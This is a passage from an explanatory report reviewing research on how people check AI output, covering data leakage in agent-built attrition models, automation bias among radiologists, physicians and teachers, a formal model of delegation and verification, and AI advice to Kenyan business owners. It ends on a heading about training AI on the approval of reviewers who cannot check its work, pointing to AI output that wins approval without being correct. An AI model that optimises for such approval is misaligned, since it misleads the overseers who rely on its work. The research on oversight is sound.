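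Leakage is common well outside this task. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reports it in two legal datasets, where some case descriptions named the statute a model was meant to predict. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) describes it as a persistent error in machine-learning research and lists unusually high accuracy among its signs. An experienced data scientist is suspicious of 99% accuracy on a problem like attrition, but someone new to the field sees it as success.

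### What the twenty professionals handed in

The participants were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers at one large technology company. Ma and colleagues used the participants' ratings of their own data-science skills to divide them into eight experts (the five data scientists, two product managers and an engineer) and twelve novices. Everyone had 30 minutes and the same coding agent, GitHub Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company had previously given the task to job candidates, who had several days and no AI. In pilot runs where the agent received only the brief, it produced a model with data leakage by default and reported accuracy of about 90% or more.

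Of the 20 notebooks, 15 contained a trained model, and 11 of those had label leakage. The leakage appeared in the notebooks of seven of the nine novices who trained a model (78%) and four of the six experts who did (67%). With so few people, this is not a meaningful difference.

Most experts also missed the leakage, which suggests that it was hard to catch in general and not just beyond a novice's competence. But half an hour is far less time than a data scientist would normally have, and the only two people who recognised or deliberately avoided the leakage were both data scientists. Two novices also ended up with models that did not leak, but no novice showed any awareness of the problem, so this was probably due to luck or the agent. Their approval would have been no more reliable than that of the seven novices whose models did leak.

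After the session, the researchers asked participants what their model was, how they had defined leaving, which inputs the model used, whether the data recorded who had left, and whether the model had leakage. Experts averaged 51% on these questions and novices 22%. Among those who could have answered, four of seven experts could explain the model's inputs, compared with one of ten novices. No novice scored above 60%, but three of the eight experts scored zero.

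### Delegating, reviewing and running out of time

Only four participants, all experts, both directed the agent's method and criticised its results in detail. They tended to look at the data before asking the agent for a model. Novices more often pasted in the whole brief, let the agent choose the approach and skimmed the output.

Some novices tried to check the AI's work. One designer read through the agent's output and admitted, "cannot really pick out issues, but I will keep reading". That designer's notebook scored 38% for validity, as did the notebook of another designer who tried to read line by line. Two other novices had the AI do the checking. One had agents criticise each other's work, and the other asked the agent whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both notebooks were complete but had data leakage. The correct answer to the question about requirements was still yes,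 because a notebook can contain every output the brief listed and have meaningless results.

Experts who delegated heavily did little better. Being able to find errors helps only if the expert reviews the work. One data scientist handed the work to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result, explaining, "I don't verify thousands of lines of code."

Participants who examined the work finished less of it, at least within 30 minutes. The seven who understood their work best had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the eleven who understood it least. One data scientist answered every question about the work correctly but had finished only an eighth of it, while two designers had complete notebooks and scored zero for understanding. Validity averaged 62% for the group with better understanding and 51% for the other group, but that difference could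 easily be chance.

The scoring may explain part of this trade-off, because it excluded questions about stages a participant never reached. The trade-off might also shrink if participants had more time. Still, a manager judging by what was on the page would have wrongly preferred the novices' notebooks, since half of the novices had a working pipeline with example outputs, compared with only two of the eight experts.

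Asking people how closely they supervise the AI may not help that manager either. Before the session, participants placed themselves on a five-level scale, from leaving a task to the AI to staying fully involved. The researchers later rated what each person had done. Seven of the twelve novices overstated their involvement and none understated it, with an average gap of about one level. The experts rated themselves accurately on average. The self-ratings described participants' usual work, though, and the novices may well supervise more closely when they know the subject.

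### Why trust did not track quality

Ma and colleagues also asked participants beforehand how much they trusted AI with data-science tasks and how comfortable they were delegating to it. Those who trusted it more were more confident afterward that their output was good (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect) and more satisfied with how they had used the AI, but their notebooks were no more complete or valid.

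This makes sense if participants could not see most of the errors. Confidence normally falls when work goes wrong, but here the code ran and the accuracy was high, so trusting participants saw no reason for doubt during the session. Everyone also used the same agent, so differences in trust could not come from some participants having a better one.

Distrust didn't help much by itself, because a sceptic who can't judge the work has to accept or reject all of it. The designer who kept reading had the lowest trust score of the twenty and said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." The designer rated both the success of the work and confidence in it at 1 out of 5. That low confidence was justified, but it didn't lead the designer to the fault.

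Trust and expertise were also correlated in this group (0.51), and only one expert counted as sceptical. Twenty people are too few to separate their effects, so the finding is more a reason to run a larger study than a result to rely on. For now, it suggests that a colleague's confidence in AI-assisted work outside their field may mostly reflect how they feel about AI.

### Eight planted errors, reviewed without AI

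Participants then spent another 30 minutes on two review exercises without AI. They edited a plan and criticised a finished notebook. Both were about which employees had adopted Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether using it was associated with more or fewer meetings and emails. Ma and colleagues had planted eight errors.

| Planted error | Caught by (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Removes the people who never used Copilot, so nobody can calculate an adoption rate | 14 |
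| Measures adoption by active days only | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 12 |
| Presents correlations to stakeholders as a bar chart | 8 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion, and reads it as cause and effect | 5 |
| Scales the chart so that near-zero correlations look very different | 3 |
| Describes a cleaning step that the code does not perform, and selects columns it never uses | 0 |
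| Never states that the correlations were close to zero | 0 |

Participants caught 51% of the first five errors, which a reader can find in the text of the plan or notebook. They caught 5% of the last three, which a reader can find only by comparing the notebook's claims with its code or numbers. The gap is partly due to the first five errors appearing in both exercises and the last three only in the notebook. It is still large in the notebook alone, where participants raised 28% of the first five, though some may not have repeated a criticism they had already made of the plan.

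In the last error in the table, the correlations were about −0.005, which means no relationship. The text below them explained what a high or negative correlation would mean but left out the actual finding. Nobody remarked on this, including the five data scientists. Recognising that −0.005 is close to zero takes very little statistics, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. People seem to have reviewed the argument in the text and assumed that the numbers supported it.

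This is a problem for anyone who checks an analysis by reading it, because AI-written analyses usually come with fluent text. The counts pool all 20 participants, so readers can't tell from them how much better the experts did. They also leave out false alarms, so a participant who criticised everything would have scored well.

### What a non-expert can check

A consultant can get Python code from ChatGPT but needs a standard independent of ChatGPT to check the result. BCG's consultants generally had one for the sales data, because cleaning data with other tools is often part of their job. The office manager can check the customer database by logging out and trying to open the table. The novices in the attrition task had no records of real departures to check their results against, and the only number that looked like a test result was the accuracy score computed with leaked data.

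Subject experts often rely on the AI's account as well. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) records how biologists convinced themselves that an agent's analysis of their data was right. They consulted the agent's written explanation 50 times, a built-in AI reviewer 18 times and their existing knowledge 14 times. The researchers, who were not biologists, did not judge whether the analyses were correct. An explanation can help. If it states that the label comes from meeting hours, which are also an input, a data scientist will see at once that this is circular, but a designer may read the same sentence as a description of careful work.

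Software can help find errors that specialists already know about. *MLE-STAR* (2025), a system in which AI agents build machine-learning models, includes a separate agent that inspects the data preparation for leaks from the test set and rewrites the code if it finds one. This agent could catch the fault in the mortgage plan even if the user did not know that such faults exist. It is not designed to find circular labels, however, which can be hard for AI to spot even with instructions. Ma and colleagues had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, draft the notebook scores using a rubric that described the circularity in detail. Two researchers with data-science expertise then checked all 160 scores and corrected 15, most of them on the leakage item, where the model had sometimes missed the problem.

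## Doctors and teachers reviewing wrong AI output in their own field

Radiologists reading mammograms and teachers marking exercises often catch errors that a lay reviewer would miss. But when researchers gave experts wrong advice in their own field, the experts accepted a lot of it.

An expert may be unable to see an error, as the freelancers often were with surgery, or may be able to see it but go along with the AI anyway. Giving the work to a better-informed reviewer helps with the first problem but much less with the second, because that reviewer may also defer to the AI.

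### Mammograms, chest X-rays and brain scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

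| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience, resisted wrong AI suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. They were still wrong in more than half of those cases. When the suggestions were right, all three experience groups scored about the same. A hospital that tested its radiologists mostly on cases the AI gets right would therefore see little difference between experienced and inexperienced readers.

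Five people are too few to give a precise figure for the top group. The AI was also simulated, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. Every reading came with an AI suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without one.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each person diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI.

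On the two cases with incorrect advice, 28% of the radiologists got both right and 28% got both wrong. Among the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. Radiologists therefore got about 50% of these cases right and the other physicians about 38%, a gap of only 12 or 13 points.

The radiologists rated inaccurate advice as clearly worse than accurate advice, while the other physicians rated it only a little worse. The radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as coming from AI, but this distrust did not affect their accuracy.

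Experienced reviewers are sometimes much less likely than inexperienced ones to be misled by wrong AI output. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 63% of the time without AI and 23% of the time with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time in both cases, though each group gave only 30 ratings.

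### Physicians with advice from ChatGPT

Dratsch's and Gaube's experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because neither used a language model that could generate arguments for its diagnosis. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested one in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in the randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

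In *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, Bihorac (2026) describes one of these errors. The patient had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with the muscle disease myasthenia gravis. The AI recommended a diagnosis of ALS instead, citing an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received. A physician could have noticed the missing test without knowing much neurology.

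Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT recommendations averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the drop may have been larger among those who read the flawed advice.

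However, the comparison group had correct advice on every case, so some of the difference may reflect help to that group rather than harm to the other. The trial also doesn't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be between 1 and 14 points.

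A physician who had no idea what was wrong could also have gained by ignoring any recommendation with a bad rating, so the gain doesn't show that these physicians could already see the errors and only needed a reason to look.

Experience may matter less when a model's output is deliberately misleading. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) found that clinical experience gave no clear protection among 225 physicians who received harmful advice in their own field.

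### Separating inability from deference

The simplest way to separate the two failures is to ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from an AI system, CORA, with the textbook or guideline passages it cited, and could change their own. CORA produced the errors itself, and none were planted.

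CORA helped the physicians overall, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions.

| Physician's answer before seeing CORA's wrong one | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 |
| Right | Wrong | 17 |
| Right | Right | 31 |

Of the 61 decisions that ended in a wrong answer, 44 (72%) look like inability, and a better-informed dermatologist might have answered them correctly. The other 17 (28%) look like deference. The physician had already given the right answer in those cases, so lack of knowledge was not the obvious problem.

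The division is rough. A physician who picks a wrong answer alone might still recognise that CORA's answer is wrong, and it is sensible to give up a first answer that was a lucky guess. Physicians' reasons for changing their answers also make the division less clear. When they judged that at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support.

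Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct. A physician persuaded by such a passage has tried to check the work but misjudged the evidence, so the failure is partly due to inability. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have judged that a passage supported the answer because they were already inclined to agree with it.

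The rate of deference depends on the denominator. The 17 reversals are 35% of the 48 cases in which a physician started out right and CORA was wrong, but 2% of all decisions. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, then repeated the task with AI two weeks later. The reversal rate was about 7%. Time pressure did not make reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

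### Automation bias and attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. Unlike the freelancers, whose confirmation bias affected how they interpreted their research, a reviewer with automation bias may do no research at all. Rosbach and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, where people accept a wrong output, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

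One explanation is that people turn their attention elsewhere when a machine seems to be handling a task. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces this explanation to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on aviation, medicine and the military.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment from July 2026. Yan Chen and colleagues had ten mammogram readers interpret cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI. Lack of skill can't explain the drop, because the same readers had detected many more of these cancers without the tool.

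The readers looked slightly less at those cases. Their eyes settled on a spot 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and stayed for 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes alone seem too small to explain a 32-point fall. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it. Readers also raised fewer false alarms on healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, so they may have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round.

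The way an AI presents its advice also affects how often experts follow it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), radiologists saw diagnoses from GPT-4 in different formats. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed it 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses chose the top one between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong.

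The researchers assigned the formats at random, so differences in expertise probably don't explain such a large gap. But GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in each format, and some of its errors may have been harder to recognise. Step-by-step reasoning also gives a radiologist something to check, whereas someone without the training may only find it persuasive. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a skin-diagnosis experiment by Xu and colleagues in which explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

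### Teachers with the right answer on the screen

An experiment with teachers came closer to isolating deference because it removed nearly all the difficulty of grading. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in their own subject, along with a checklist marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. The teachers then gave their own scores.

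The suggested score was always wrong. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair score was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair score was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly chose whether to tell each teacher that the score came from a colleague or from an AI.

| Suggested score | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
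|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

*Average distance between the teacher's score and the fair score, in points.*

For harsh scores, the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22% of 1.38, after adjusting for differences between teachers. For lenient scores, the difference between the labels could easily be chance, though the label may still have an effect. Silicon Canals, a news site, gives a p-value of 0.685 for that comparison, which implies a margin of error of about half a point either way, wide enough to include an increase as large as the one for harsh scores.

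The label matters less than the teachers' general failure to correct the score. A teacher who left a 5 unchanged would be three points off, and teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh score were still 1.4 points off on average. Lack of ability can't explain much of this error, because anyone could work out the fair score from the checklist. Some teachers may have graded by other standards, such as giving partial credit for a wrong answer. Since everyone saw a suggested score, the experiment can't show how far apart their scores would have been without one.

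Experts seem to defer to advice in general, though advice from AI has a modest extra effect in some cases. Gaube and colleagues found that labeling advice as coming from an AI or a human made no difference to diagnostic accuracy. In *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist.

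Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harsh scoring as a sign of competence. This is possible, but teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague even when its score was harsh. They also gave these ratings after marking, and Silicon Canals notes that a teacher who has just let a score stand has a reason to rate its source well.

*Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most of the teachers said they did not want to use AI for grading. Their stated trust was a poor guide to how well they reviewed, as it was for the professionals who built attrition models. The effect of the AI label on harsh scores was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

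### When experts have reasons to defer

Deferring to an AI is often sensible. In the dermatology experiment, there were 171 cases where CORA was right and the physicians had started out wrong. They switched to its answer in 110 of them and failed to in the other 61. When CORA was wrong, they gave up 17 right answers. A general warning to distrust AI could prevent some of those 17 errors, but it could also lead physicians to reject correct advice more often.

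Radiologists can also give an AI's predictions too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that this was part of the reason AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. Experts need a way to tell which recommendations to doubt, and trusting all of them more or less doesn't provide one.

Doctors may also have a legal reason to go along with advice they believe is wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research suggesting that they could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagree with an AI. This incentive to sign off could remain even if a hospital sent every scan to the ideal specialist.

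## A model of why weak checkers also check less

Some reviewers probably approve wrong AI output because checking it properly isn't worth the effort to them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, models this choice mathematically. In the model, people who are bad at finding errors also have less reason to look for them. They may accept everything an AI produces, even though they are rational and know exactly how often it is wrong.

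### The worker's choice

A worker with a task chooses two numbers between 0 and 1. The first, *d*, is the probability of giving the task to an AI (here *d* stands for delegation, not the detection rate). The second, *s*, is the effort the worker puts into checking the AI's output.

A worker who puts effort *s* into checking finds an error with probability φ(*s*). This probability is zero at zero effort, and each extra bit of effort raises it by less than the one before. How fast it rises depends on α, which Huang and colleagues call verification reliability. In their main example, φ(*s*) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*). At full effort (*s* = 1), a worker with α = 1 finds 67% of errors, while a worker with α = 0.1 finds 17%.

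A worker who finds an error redoes the task without the AI. If p_w is the worker's chance of getting the task right and p_a is the AI's, the chance of a correct result is

p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w.

The first term covers tasks the worker does personally, and the second covers tasks the AI gets right. The third covers tasks where the AI makes an error, the worker notices it, and the worker's own attempt succeeds.

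The worker gains *b* from a correct result, loses ℓ from a wrong one, and pays for any effort:

U(d, s) = b·p(d, s) − ℓ(1 − p(d, s)) − cost(d, s).

Doing or redoing the task costs C_w, checking costs *s*, and the AI is free.

For a given amount of checking, the worker's utility is a straight line in *d*. The worker does best by always delegating if the line slopes up and never delegating if it slopes down. A tiny change in ability that changes the slope from negative to positive therefore moves *d* from 0 to 1. Real people are less extreme. Huang and colleagues show that an extra penalty that grows with *d*² produces a range of partial delegation, but the rest of the pattern still holds.

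### A worked example

Suppose the worker gets the task right 75% of the time, the AI gets it right 65% of the time, *b* + ℓ is 14, and doing the task personally takes effort worth 2.5. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 1.4, but saves 2.5 in effort. A worker who can't check at all is therefore still better off delegating.

Each error the worker finds is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8, because redoing the task works 75% of the time and subtracts 2.5 from the payoff. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so finding every error would be worth 2.8 per task. The first bit of effort finds errors at a rate of 2α, so it adds 5.6α per unit to the payoff and subtracts 1. If α is below about 0.18, the worker does best not to check at all. Above that, the best amount of effort is (√(5.6α) − 1)/(2α).

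| α | Best effort | Errors caught | Correct results | Worker's gain from AI | Employer's gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

*Calculated from the formulas and default values of Huang and colleagues. Gains are relative to the worker doing every task without AI.*

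The worker gains in every row, but the employer loses in the first two because it has more at stake in the result (26 versus 14) and bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. A worker needs an α of about 0.47 for results to be as good as they were without AI, so some workers check every output and still get worse results than they did without it.

Effort matters most near the bottom of the scale. The workers in the last two rows put in about the same effort, and the better one catches more errors only because of greater skill. Effort peaks at an α of about 0.7 and then falls slightly, because very good checkers can stop sooner.

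Now suppose the worker is faster, so that delegating the task saves only 1. Delegating without checking is no longer worthwhile, because it loses 1.4. The worker does everything personally until α reaches about 0.35, then switches abruptly to delegating everything and checking it with an effort of 0.75. That much checking catches 35% of errors, so a small improvement in checking ability lowers the success rate from 75% to 74%.

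A better AI can make results worse. If its success rate rises from 65% to 70%, this fast worker loses only 0.7 by delegating without checking, so doing so becomes worthwhile. A fast worker with an α below about 0.18 then stops doing the task personally, and success falls from 75% to 70%. This problem goes away once the AI is better than the worker, since accepting everything from an AI that is right 85% of the time beats the worker's own 75%. But errors are then so rare that checking isn't worthwhile for the fast worker unless α is above about 0.35, so more people would let the remaining errors through.

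### Why telling people to check may not help

An employer who sees that the worker with α = 0.1 never checks anything might reasonably ask for more care. If this worker checked as hard as the one with α = 1, they would catch 12% of errors and raise their success rate from 65% to 68%. They would gain 0.34 from the higher success rate but lose 0.68 from the effort of checking, so they have good reason to ignore the request or check only superficially. Even at full effort, their success rate would reach only 69%, which is lower than if they did the task without AI.

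Paying people to check has a similar limit. Huang and colleagues consider a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort, which lowers the α at which checking becomes worthwhile from about 0.18 to 0.14. More workers would check, but the new checkers would be weak and catch little. The employer would also have to observe their effort, and time spent looking at a document is a poor measure of it.

Raising the stakes works better in the example. If *b* + ℓ doubles to 28, the worker with α = 0.1 goes back to doing the task personally rather than checking better, and success returns to 75%. The office manager has never been able to write database code, so doesn't have this option.

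The model also leaves out people like the office manager because Huang and colleagues restrict it to workers who would be willing to do the task without AI, and assume that whoever finds an error will also try to fix it. If the manager suspected that the tax rate was wrong, they would need a bookkeeper. Having a bookkeeper available makes finding an error more valuable, because someone can correct it, but it doesn't help the manager find the error.

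### When α varies or people misjudge it

The basic model gives each worker a single α for the whole task, which hides the mismatch that matters most here, a difference in α between parts of the task. Suppose a worker delegates a layout and a tax calculation, each with the numbers from the first example, and has an α of 1 for the layout and 0.1 for the tax calculation. The worker will check the layout fairly hard and not check the tax calculation at all. The layout will be right 80% of the time and the tax calculation 65%. Someone who assumed the average α of 0.55 for both would predict 76% for each. They would also see the worker putting real effort into checking and have no reason to suspect that all of it goes into the layout.

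Huang and colleagues hold α constant across parts but let tasks vary in difficulty, with harder ones costing more to check. Doubling the cost of checking has essentially the same effect as halving α. On their hardest tasks, the AI is right only 30% of the time and the worker 50%. If doing a task of medium difficulty costs the worker 2.5, checking the hardest ones is worthwhile only when α is above about 0.54, compared with 0.18 for medium ones. A worker with an α of 0.4 would therefore check the medium tasks and accept the hardest ones unread, even though the AI gets most of those wrong, because the hardest tasks cost a lot to check and redo, and the second attempt fails half the time.

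The model also assumes that workers know their own α and the AI's success rate. Huang and colleagues relax only the assumption about the AI. If the fast worker has a low α and believes the AI is right 70% of the time when it is right only 65% of the time, they will delegate without checking, and their success rate will fall from 75% to 65%.

The same formulas show what happens when people misjudge α, which seems at least as likely. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers became more confident in wrong ones, so they evidently overrated what their research could detect. Suppose the fast worker has an α of 0.1 but believes it is 1. This worker will delegate everything, check it hard and expect 81% of results to be right, but only 69% will be. The slower worker from the first example would do slightly better by being overconfident, because they were going to delegate anyway and will now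 do some checking. In both cases the worker believes they have reviewed the output and will say so if their employer asks.

The model also makes checking look better than it is, because its workers never reject a correct output. People in the GPT-3.5 experiment rejected about 18% of correct outputs. If the worker with α = 1 did the same and then redid those tasks, the success rate would be about 77% instead of 80%.

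Huang and colleagues chose illustrative default numbers to make the thresholds visible. They also fitted the model to one clinician from the X-ray data of Agarwal and colleagues, but the estimate of α depends on a single case, because the clinician was fully correct on 15 of 38 cases with AI and the AI alone was fully correct on 14. The model is therefore more useful for explaining how weak checking could become no checking than for predicting how often that happens.

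### An AI business adviser in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested what happens when people have to decide what to do with AI advice of mixed quality. In 2023 they recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave a random half access to a WhatsApp adviser built on GPT-4, which answered each business question with three to five suggestions. The other half received standard business guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

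The adviser had no clear effect on average revenues and profits. But Otis and colleagues had planned in advance to compare owners above and below the median for earlier performance. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, low performers did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while high performers may have done over 15% better. The loss among low performers and the difference between the groups are fairly well established, but the gain among high performers is less certain.

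The two groups did not seem to receive different advice. They sent similar numbers of messages about similar topics, and a program given either the questions or the answers identified an owner's group no better than chance. The groups differed in what they did next. Low performers with the adviser more often described advertising or cutting prices, while high performers described more specific changes. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives examples such as a cybercafe owner who rented out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

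This looks like a difference in α, since some owners were apparently better at picking out the suggestions that suited their business. But data in the online appendix by Otis and colleagues are a reason for caution. Access to the adviser raised the share of low performers who mentioned discounts or advertising from 41% to about 53%, but 55% of high performers without the adviser mentioned them too. Discounts and advertising can't be bad for everyone, so the low performers' mistake, if it was one, must have been using them in the wrong business or in the wrong way. High performers may also have had more money or better premises, which would make the more specific ideas easier to carry out.

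The explanation has changed since a February 2024 draft, in which Otis and colleagues concluded that low performers did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. Nobody directly measured how well the owners could tell good suggestions from bad ones. The researchers grouped the owners by past performance, which is closer to p_w than to α.

The trial also doesn't fit the purely rational version of the model very well. In that version, access to AI never leaves workers worse off by their own judgment, because they can always ignore it, and the employer bears the losses. The Kenyan owners had no employer, so they bore the losses themselves. They may have accepted lower profits to spend less time thinking, but it seems more likely that they overestimated the quality of the advice or their ability to judge it.

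The researchers told everyone with the adviser, before they started using it, that its suggestions might be wrong or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about which ones to use. The low performers still lost money. Nobody got the adviser without the warning, so the trial can't show whether the warning helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent those losses.

### Where weaker workers gained most

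Many workplace studies have found the opposite pattern. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant increased the number of issues they resolved per hour by 15% on average. Novice and less skilled agents improved by 30% or more, and the most experienced hardly at all. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 software developers and found that a coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%, with larger effects among the less experienced.

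The model is consistent with this even if weaker workers are not good at checking. An agent who would answer 50% of questions correctly on their own gains 15 percentage points by accepting everything from an AI that is right 65% of the time. An agent who would get 85% right gains nothing that way and has to find the AI's errors to benefit. Gaps narrow when the AI is better than the weaker workers at the task, whatever their α. The support assistant in Brynjolfsson's study had also learned from the conversations of successful agents, so novices were in effect using their colleagues' expertise.

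Results also depend on what a study measures. Customers often notice when a fix doesn't work, which gives a support agent a check that the owner of a struggling shop lacks. But a programming task can count as complete even if the code contains a security flaw that nobody has noticed. Speed and satisfaction can also improve without better answers. In a field experiment at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found shorter chats and higher customer ratings, but no fall in repeat contacts. It also found signs that the AI assistant disrupted the work of the best agents.

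Studies of coding conflict even on who benefits. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 developers by Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in which mainly experienced developers gained. Different tools and kinds of work could explain why this conflicts with Cui's experiments. Experienced developers would gain more on work where the AI makes many mistakes that only they can spot, much as people who could already code gained more from ChatGPT on BCG's prediction task.

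Cruces and colleagues ran their own experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina, who read an email from a fictional boss, worked through business information and wrote a reply diagnosing the problem. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than people with less. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.14. The task needed no specialist knowledge, so participants could check the assistant's work against the information they were given.

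Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. The people who had used the assistant did no worse than the others, so it had not simply replaced their thinking, but the education gap among them was back up to 0.20. Those who had leaned heavily on the assistant had written good replies whether or not they put in much effort, so a boss who read only the replies would have had trouble telling them apart. Only those who had also worked hard did substantially better on the later questions.

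In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) propose that which users benefit from AI depends on who bears the *judgement burden*, the work of separating good AI output from bad. If users have to do it, stronger users benefit more, but if an expert does it first, weaker users can benefit too. They studied a first-year economics course at a British university where, for one half of the course, a tutor checked and corrected AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides before students saw them. Marks on that half were about 2.3 out of 50 higher than the other half and the previous year would have predicted, and about three-quarters of the average gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth of students.

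The model would predict this if a tutor's corrections raise p_a for students who can't find the errors themselves. But weaker students may have needed extra study material more than stronger ones did. No group received the same material without the tutor's corrections, so the study can't show how much the checking contributed.

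## Training AI on the approval of reviewers who cannot check its work

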